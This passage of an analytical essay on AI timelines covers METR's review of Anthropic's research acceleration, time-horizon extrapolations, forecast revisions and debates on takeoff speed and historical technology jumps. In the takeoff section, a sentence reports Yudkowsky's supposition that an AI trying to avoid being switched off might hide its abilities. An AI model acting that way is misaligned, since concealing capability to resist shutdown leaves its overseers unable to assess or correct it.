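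METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had received a job offer from the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement because so much of the evidence is secret. These details affect how far they can do so, though they don't suggest that the result is wrong.

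Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that it hadn't reached this factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the company was less definite in the private version of the same document, where it put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that it had passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

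METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the report's public version understated the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

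### Does the measured speed-up fit the models?

The production function gives a rough check on METR's estimate. By Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, effective compute used to grow at a rate of 2.4 a year, with 1.3 coming from training compute and 1.1 from better algorithms. If AI makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast and training compute keeps growing at 1.3, the total rate must be 4.3. Algorithms would then have to supply 3.0, about 2.7 times their earlier rate.

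The next table shows how much AI would have to multiply research labour to achieve this, again with λ at 0.7. The rows apply METR's 80% share to its low, central and high figures. The last column uses a labour weight of 0.33 and keeps experiment compute on its old trend.

| Overall pace due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed if only labour matters | Labour needed if its weight is 0.33 |
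|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | 1.5× | 1.8× | 6× |
| 1.8× | 2.7× | 4.2× | 80× |
| 2.6× | 4.5× | 8.5× | 670× |

This is an illustration, since it uses one company's inputs to explain another company's results and assumes that benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Still, the gap between the last two columns is very large. A fourfold gain in labour lies between Kwa's estimate for coding agents and what Anthropic's staff report about themselves, but nobody claims an eightyfold gain.

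If METR's central figure is right, experiment compute probably limits research less than the spending shares suggest, or AI is helping researchers learn more from each experiment. Either would make fast feedback more likely. If the true figure is near the low end, a sixfold gain in labour would be enough to produce it even with compute as the main input, and the compute bottleneck could be as severe as its proponents think.

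A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI assistance can raise the speed of research to a new level and leave it there. If the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over nearly all the research, even with the same stock of chips. No company has handed over that much of its research yet. Until one does, forecasters have to decide whether to extend the faster trend since October 2025, assume further acceleration or treat part of the speed-up as a one-off gain.

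## Turning measured trends into dates and revising them

To turn a trend in AI progress into a date, a forecaster chooses something to measure, estimates how fast it is growing and decides what level counts as arrival. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the rest is arithmetic:

**time until arrival = log₂(arrival level / present level) × doubling time**

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon.

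### How METR measures the time horizon

Benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, so no single test can be used to compare early language models with current ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks and ranking them all by the time a skilled person needs. The tasks ranged from steps of software work that take a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR ran each model on the tasks, fitted a curve relating its success rate to task length, and used the curve to find the length at which the model succeeded half the time. This was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, five minutes for GPT-4, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

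A 50-minute horizon means that the AI has even odds of completing tasks like METR's that take a person 50 minutes. It doesn't mean that the AI works for 50 minutes, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

### From 16 hours to a date

In March 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, and 7 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long.

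| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate of April 2026 | About May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | March 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The choice of growth rate moves the forecast date for AI to complete year-long tasks by more than two years. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the fast trend is temporary. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct results. Developers started with very little of this training, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share of compute, it can't keep growing at that rate. The post's best guess was that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027.

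METR's updated measurements, published on 20 November 2026, didn't show the slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If it was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and keeps doubling at that rate, it would reach month-long tasks in April 2027 and year-long ones in May 2028. Both dates are close to those in the middle row of the table.

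### Why the dates are less solid than they look

The starting point is uncertain. METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks at the time were too short to test models with longer horizons properly. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table should be earlier by one doubling time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks for the November update, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them.

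A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam. That is two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so if each doubling takes four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length eight months later. The two horizons used to grow together, but the 50% horizon has recently grown faster, according to a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, and some METR staff suspect this is partly measurement noise.

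METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated their messiness at 3.2 out of 16 on average and gave none more than 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend was similar for the tidier and messier tasks in the set, but the set has no tasks as messy as writing such a paper. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

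In the opposite direction, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, rather than the four times its author had expected. So the same model can be more than a year "ahead" or "behind", depending on the kind of work.

The most relevant tasks for forecasting automated research are those that AI companies' own researchers hand to their models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling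 every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, since the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks measured. But it suggests that two forecasters could disagree completely about the pace of progress on the same work if one cares about what AI can sometimes do and the other about what it can do reliably.

Naam bases his case on the 80% figures, putting the horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks, after allowing for badly specified ones, and about nine minutes on Google's. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap at OpenAI stayed at 33-fold, every milestone would come five doublings later, or 20 months at four months per doubling. The delay would be longer if the gap keeps widening.

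Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Redwood Research had estimated that horizons on companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The true delay is probably somewhere in the wide range between these estimates.

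The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing with Ernest Davis in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects the whole idea of measuring tasks by how long they take people. He argues that this time depends on too many things, and that one could assemble a set of reading and counting tasks that gave GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another that gave it 20 minutes. He is right that the level is partly arbitrary. At a four-month doubling time, a 40-fold error of this kind would move a forecast date by about 21 months, which is a serious error but doesn't make the forecast useless. The objection is more damaging if different kinds of task improve at different rates, because then no single correction works.

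Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to human-level AI, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't give its date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, at 80% success. An AI might complete year-long software projects and still be poor at managing people or learning a new job.

### Other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. It has been rising by about 14 points a year, but no score is agreed to represent human-level AI, so forecasters convert the index into other measures. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The conversion adds little independent evidence. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, so both the index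 and the time horizon may overstate progress in other fields.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues adopted as their preferred measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1, because an AI that doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

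Surveys of Anthropic's staff would have supported a much faster rate. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and then to five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

The present uplift is just as uncertain. METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If the alternative was having no agents at all, this means 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of about 1.7 for research work in general.

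Revenue is easier to measure, and it reflects what customers find useful. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it developed the automated coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, and an AI kept for internal research would bring in no revenue from customers.

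The next table shows how much some of these doubts change the date. It assumes that horizons double every four months, the uplift gain doubles every five months, and revenue grows sixfold a year.

| Measure | Change in the input | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Automated coder needs three years, not one | 6 months |
| Time horizon | Real-work horizon is 33 times shorter | 20 months |
| Coding uplift | Automated coder needs 32×, not 20× | 3.5 months |
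| Coding uplift | Present uplift is 1.04×, not 2× | 23 months |
| Revenue | Arrival level is three times higher | 7 months |

Uplift has the advantage that its arrival level hardly matters. Its weakness is the present value, which better studies could measure.

### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it changed its forecast, so its record is a useful example of how forecasters revise their dates. The forecast dates are medians.

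| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had, largely because AI speeds up research less in the new model before it can do all the coding. Replying to a reader on the project's blog, one member said he was eager to get real data on these early speed-ups to compare with the model.

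In April, with new measurements from METR and three newly tested models, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If ten doublings remained, for example, Kokotajlo's change alone would bring the date forward by 15 months. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which would bring the date forward by another six months. He based the new doubling time on data, but he lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That model's score had already helped to shorten the doubling time, so he may have counted some of its success twice.

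By August the group had three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, and was surprised at how closely the resulting dates agreed. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. The members still disagreed with one another. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ended in April 2030, Brendan Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070.

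### The November revision

METR's investigation at Anthropic then supplied the data the group had wanted. Lifland and colleagues used it to derive a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI, which their August models had all given a probability below 4%.

They responded partly by filtering their model's runs. The AI Futures Model produces a range of dates by simulating the future many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. The group kept those values but considered only the runs that matched the new estimate of AI's acceleration in November 2026, which was 1.7 times. This method, called conditioning, gives more weight to input values that produce the estimated acceleration. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher among the matching runs was February 2027. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2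 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November figure.

They compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's reported gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
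| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point keeps adding more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software is enough to sustain the feedback loop | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The matching runs describe the real world | February 2027 |

The two dates for uplift per index point depend on when AI began to help. The July date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier and that all the speed-up has come since. The first three methods are conservative in that they leave out any further acceleration from automation, but staff may exaggerate their gains.

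The group's members moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and now give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several use Anthropic's data, and METR's partly redacted report was the largest single influence. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misjudged what caused the acceleration, several of these dates will be wrong for the same reason.

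AI itself may have contributed less to the acceleration than it seems. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain it, but other inputs might. If they do, an extrapolation of AI's own contribution would start from too high a value.

Data from OpenAI also fit poorly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the periods overlap and the models differ. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions,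 whereas in the median run that survived the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. Preliminary tests that Halstead cited in August partly support that run, because Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on research questions with verifiable answers.

### Changing a parameter or changing the model

When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the forecaster can change the model's inputs, change its structure or doubt the observation. Filtering changes only the inputs, finding the ones that best explain the surprise even if the model's structure is wrong and none of those inputs is right.

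A simple calculation shows how much trust to withdraw from the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster was 80% sure of the model's structure, and that the model gave a 4% chance of the result. If the structure was wrong, the chance was 30%. After the result, the probability that the structure is right is

**(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%**

The filtered forecast should then get about a third of the weight, and other methods the rest. The observation may also be wrong. If METR's method had a 10% chance of giving such a high figure when the true acceleration was much lower, the same calculation leaves the forecaster 60% sure of the structure.

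Changing an input is enough when separate evidence supports the new value and the model still fits everything else. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time in April passes this test, since METR measured it directly in its new data. Changing the model's structure is easier to justify when only odd combinations of inputs can explain the result, or when the forecaster has to keep adjusting inputs in the same direction. The November surprise looks more like a case for changing the structure, though the group hasn't settled on either kind of change.

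The last three revisions all moved the dates earlier, which might mean that the forecasters had been too slow to react. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this pattern alone is weak evidence. thezvi argues that forecasters should have made a large part of the November update months earlier, and points out that Anthropic's public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

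The November methods can also be tested soon. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the middle of 2027 and nobody has slowed development, more than half of the filtered runs will have predicted too early a date, while the date extrapolated from labour uplift will still be a year away.

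## Gradual arrival through specialised systems or a sudden jump

Extrapolating a trend can predict when human-level AI will arrive only if progress keeps following that trend. If AI's abilities grow gradually, people will see human-level AI coming and will probably watch several milestones pass in different years. If much of the remaining progress comes at once, the earlier trend will be of little use in predicting the date.

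Researchers have argued about whether a gradual arrival or a sudden jump is more likely since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. They call AI's rise from minor to overwhelming influence its "takeoff", but disagree on what counts as slow. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. Other writers call a takeoff slow if it lasts a few years.

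### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how AI could become general without anybody building one general machine. He reasons in steps.

1. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many separate tasks.
2. AI can take over these tasks one by one, including the tasks of AI research.
3. Each task it takes over helps developers build the next system faster.
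4. Eventually they can produce a system for almost any task on request.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, for example, a development service builds it. No single machine has to read scans, draft contracts and run factories. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explains that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

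Drexler thinks this process could produce independent agents with their own goals but doesn't need them. Any technique that let an agent improve itself would be useful to ordinary developers first. By the time somebody built a powerful self-improving agent, the world would probably already have superhuman services of every kind.

Gradual doesn't have to mean late. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler argued that services are the short path to superintelligence.

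On this account, human-level AI has no obvious day of arrival, so the forecast depends on how many services have to be ready. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten important services an 80% chance of matching people by 2035. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them will match people by then is only 11%. If one advance would bring all ten, the chance is close to 80%. The development service may be the best single service to forecast, since the others follow from it.

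Language models only partly fit this picture. The same model can write code, translate and summarise a contract, and much of this generality came from training one system on a vast range of text rather than combining specialised ones. But companies sell these models mostly as services for limited tasks, and use them to build the next models.

### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for gradual arrival without assuming any particular design. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would already be extremely useful, so the economy will change before the full version exists.

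Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3% a year, so it takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but he gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten.

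AI can fail this test even if it improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very fast growth in it barely raises total output. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The AI part starts at 1% of world output and multiplies by the same factor every year, while the rest grows 3% a year.

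| Year | World growth if the AI part triples yearly | World growth if it grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 19% | 79% |
| 4 | 42% | 216% |
| 5 | 86% | 340% |

With tripling, a four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just counts as slow. With fivefold growth, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth, although output doesn't jump in either case. OpenAI's revenue tripled or quadrupled in 2025, which suggests that the real figure could fall on either side of the line, though revenue isn't the same as output.

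The test also conflicts with early dates. A forecaster who expects both a slow takeoff and AI that doubles world output in 2030 alone must believe that output will also double between now and then, which means it would already have to be growing by about 19% a year. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should expect the takeoff to fail Christiano's test, however smoothly the technology improves.

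### Three ways a jump could happen

Human-level AI may require a crucial insight that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly at all, not by making a failed plane four times bigger. If AI research is in a similar position, progress on today's systems is little help in predicting the date, because somebody could have the missing idea next year or in forty years.

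A gradualist can reply that the first version of a new idea usually works badly, which is true of most inventions. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and nobody flew across the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. Nuclear weapons are a clear exception, because the first ones were thousands of times as powerful by weight as any earlier explosive.

Another possibility is a threshold at which existing abilities begin to work together. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years without producing technology, before one more increase, proportionally about as large as the one between monkeys and chimpanzees, led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If that whole period were compressed into AI's seventy-year history, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans would take about one year.

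Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and produced abilities useful for science and engineering only by accident, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities. If a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will probably find it early. The Astral Codex Ten post compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales staff. Its sales would jump when it opened a sales department, but few companies neglect to open one. This seems a good reason to give the evolutionary comparison little weight, although companies can also overlook things.

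However, thresholds can exist without any evolutionary accident. If any mistake ruins a 20-step job, an AI that makes a mistake on 20% of steps will finish the job about 1% of the time. If its error rate halves every year, its success rate rises to 12% after one year, then 36%, 60% and 78%. The AI goes from almost always failing to succeeding fairly reliably in four years, with no change in the underlying trend. Customers who only want finished jobs may well experience this as a jump, but researchers who measured the error rate would have expected it.

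The third route is fast feedback inside one laboratory, where AI improves the AI that does the research. Christiano responds that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. METR's findings at Anthropic fit his view so far, but a much faster stage could still follow if the feedback becomes self-sustaining.

Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth progress would look smooth from outside. If an AI's ability tripled every year on a scale where people score about 100, researchers would publish a minor paper when it rose from 5 to 15, but a rise from 66 to 200 would change everything. An AI trying to avoid being switched off might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

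### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides choose historical examples that suit them, so a systematic count should be more useful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridges to particle accelerators.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a technology stands at 600 units and improves by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equalled more. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

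They found 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years, and ten of these caused jumps that were both large and robust. Here are six of the ten.

| Event | What improved | Size in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Messages no longer had to travel by ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
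| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | Planes finally had the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

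Some of these jumps were predictable. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that planes had been getting faster for years, but couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then jumped to reflect years of improvement. Somebody who had plotted both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted this. For AI, the equivalent of range might be learning on the job. If AI can't do most jobs mainly because it can't learn them as it goes, it could become able to do them soon after somebody solves that problem. Forecasters should therefore track AI's weakest necessary ability as well as its average ability.

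The superconductor was harder to predict because physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin, and the new material worked above 90.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster expected. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of steady exponential growth. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. AI forecasters disagree about this kind of curve, so they could disagree about whether a jump had happened.

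### What the count implies for AI

Each trend averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Grace in *How well can we actually predict the future*, and the only big jumps she mentioned were nuclear weapons and superconductors. The longer search found many more, and she concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought.

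Other ways of counting give very different answers. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If AI sets five new records a year, that would mean a 7% chance of a jump each year instead of 0.1%. This is probably too high, since the average new AI record takes much less work than building a new longest bridge. Large, robust jumps also accounted for about 14% of all progress. If human-level AI is a level like any other, there is roughly a 14% chance that AI will reach it in such a jump, though this is not an estimate of when that would happen.

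The definition of a large jump is also far too demanding for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that ten years of progress at the recent rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If human-level AI is otherwise ten years away, a ten-year jump would be enough to bring it forward to today, and if it is four years away, a four-year jump would be enough. Counting every jump of ten years or more, including those in unclear trends, raises the annual rate to very roughly 0.6%. AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten years.

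Neither of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. One four-year jump in 34 years is a rate of about 3% a year, but a single event is too little evidence for a reliable base rate.

### Adding jumps to a smooth forecast

The simplest way to include jumps is to give them the same chance every year. Let S be the chance that human-level AI arrives within t years through gradual progress, and h the yearly chance of a jump large enough to bring it at once. If the two are independent,

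**chance of arrival within t years = 1 − (1 − S) × (1 − h)^t**

With h at 2%, the chance of a jump within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, even if gradual progress achieves nothing. The next table shows the effect on the median, assuming for simplicity that gradual progress also has a constant chance of success each year.

| Median without jumps | With a 0.1% yearly chance of a jump | With a 2% yearly chance |
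|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 years | 9.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 20 years | 19.4 years | 12.6 years |
| 50 years | 46.6 years | 20.3 years |

The possibility of a sudden jump changes forecasts most for people who expect a long wait. Adding a 2% annual chance of a jump raises the probability of arrival within ten years from 75% to 80% for a forecaster with a five-year median, and from 13% to 29% for one with a fifty-year median.

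A hazard of 2% is twenty times AI Impacts' yearly rate for large jumps, so history alone doesn't justify it. It is easier to defend for a jump of a few years, particularly if the forecaster thinks one missing ability is holding AI back. But many forecasters already put some probability on very early dates because something surprising might happen, and adding a separate jump hazard would count those surprises twice.

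With a constant hazard, human-level AI would also arrive without warning. If ten years passed without it, the chance of its arriving in the next ten would still be 18%, unless the forecaster took its absence as a sign that the estimated hazard had been too high, as in the base-rate calculation. The slope of a capability index wouldn't affect the chance.

A jump may also change the rate of progress that follows. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. So after a jump in AI, forecasters should probably expect faster progress in the following years, rather than the old rate from a higher starting point.

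### The evidence from recent AI

Broad measures of capability support the gradual view. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since late 2024. METR found that Anthropic made roughly two years' progress in one, but even that left the company's models only about one year ahead of their old trend at the end of the year. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted that as a jump. The steeper trend is still important for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

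A sudden gain on one test is weak evidence that overall usefulness will jump. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and the 20-step job shows how steady improvement can produce this. Some gains do seem to be real jumps. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which were far better than earlier programs at playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Neither brought human-level AI. AI Impacts found a similar difference in older technologies, where features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend and all other measures averaged 0.7.

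AI's skills are also very uneven. Genewein and colleagues list recent results including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch and a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet models couldn't design useful AI evaluations for METR. Drexler's account predicts something like this, with different services becoming superhuman in different years. The unevenness is also consistent with a threshold view, in which AI already has most of the parts and everything will change when the last one arrives. Forecasters would learn more from watching whether the weakest skills improve steadily or stay flat.

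Outsiders see progress late and in sudden steps, because companies finish models before they release them. If a company improves its models every month but releases one only every six months, each release will look like a half-year jump. Claude Mythos may have looked like a jump partly for this reason. If a company kept its best models private for two years, benchmarks would give the public no warning. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track how much of their research AI has automated, and consider this the most relevant early sign of a possible jump. They also think outsiders' estimates of this automation would be much worse if based on indirect signals.

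### Capability and adoption

Economic statistics are an even later signal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, even AGI might change the world no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. The delay comes from procurement, regulation, retraining and redesigning whole organisations.

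Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Laws and habits change much more slowly. Yudkowsky has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because the car would first need government approval.

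Slow adoption makes Christiano's argument less useful as an early warning, even if he is right about the technology. A slightly worse version of the AI may exist for years with few users, and economic output may hardly change until a much better version arrives.

Slow adoption is also poor evidence that human-level AI is far away. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without approval from regulators or customers. The gap between capability and adoption is therefore likely to be smallest in AI research, where adoption most speeds up progress towards human-level AI.

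## Safety spending, pauses and regulation

An AI company can wait before using a new model in its own research, either by choice or because a government requires it. It can also move chips and staff from making its models more capable to making them safer. These precautions can postpone human-level AI, though a pause often delays it by much less time than the pause lasts.

### Delaying capability and delaying release

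ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on what goes into research, such as compute, from longer testing of finished models. The limits slow the growth of capability. Longer testing delays only public release, since companies keep building in the meantime.

| Precaution | Effect on capability | Effect on public release |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping all training and research | Delays it | Delays it |
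| Postponing one large training run | Small delay if other research continues | Delays the next model |
| Waiting before a new model can help with research | Delays it | None at first |
| Moving chips or staff from capability research to safety | Delays it | Delays later models |
| Moving chips from customers to safety | None directly | None, but customers get less service |
| Holding back a finished model | None directly | Delays it |

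Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from customers between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter. Withholding a model this way doesn't stop the company's own researchers from using it, but it can slow research indirectly, because the company earns no money from the model to spend on chips.

Safety work can also make human-level AI arrive sooner. Christiano and others developed training on human feedback partly as safety research, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products. Anthropic is now holding back some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers (programs that detect misuse). Research that improves the classifiers will let the company sell those models sooner and spend the revenue on computing power.

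### How much goes to safety

The best available figure for compute is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that 73% was research, safety received about 4% of the company's compute, or roughly $240 million of the $5.56 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. The real amount could easily be quite different, since the 73% includes free users and one week may not be typical.

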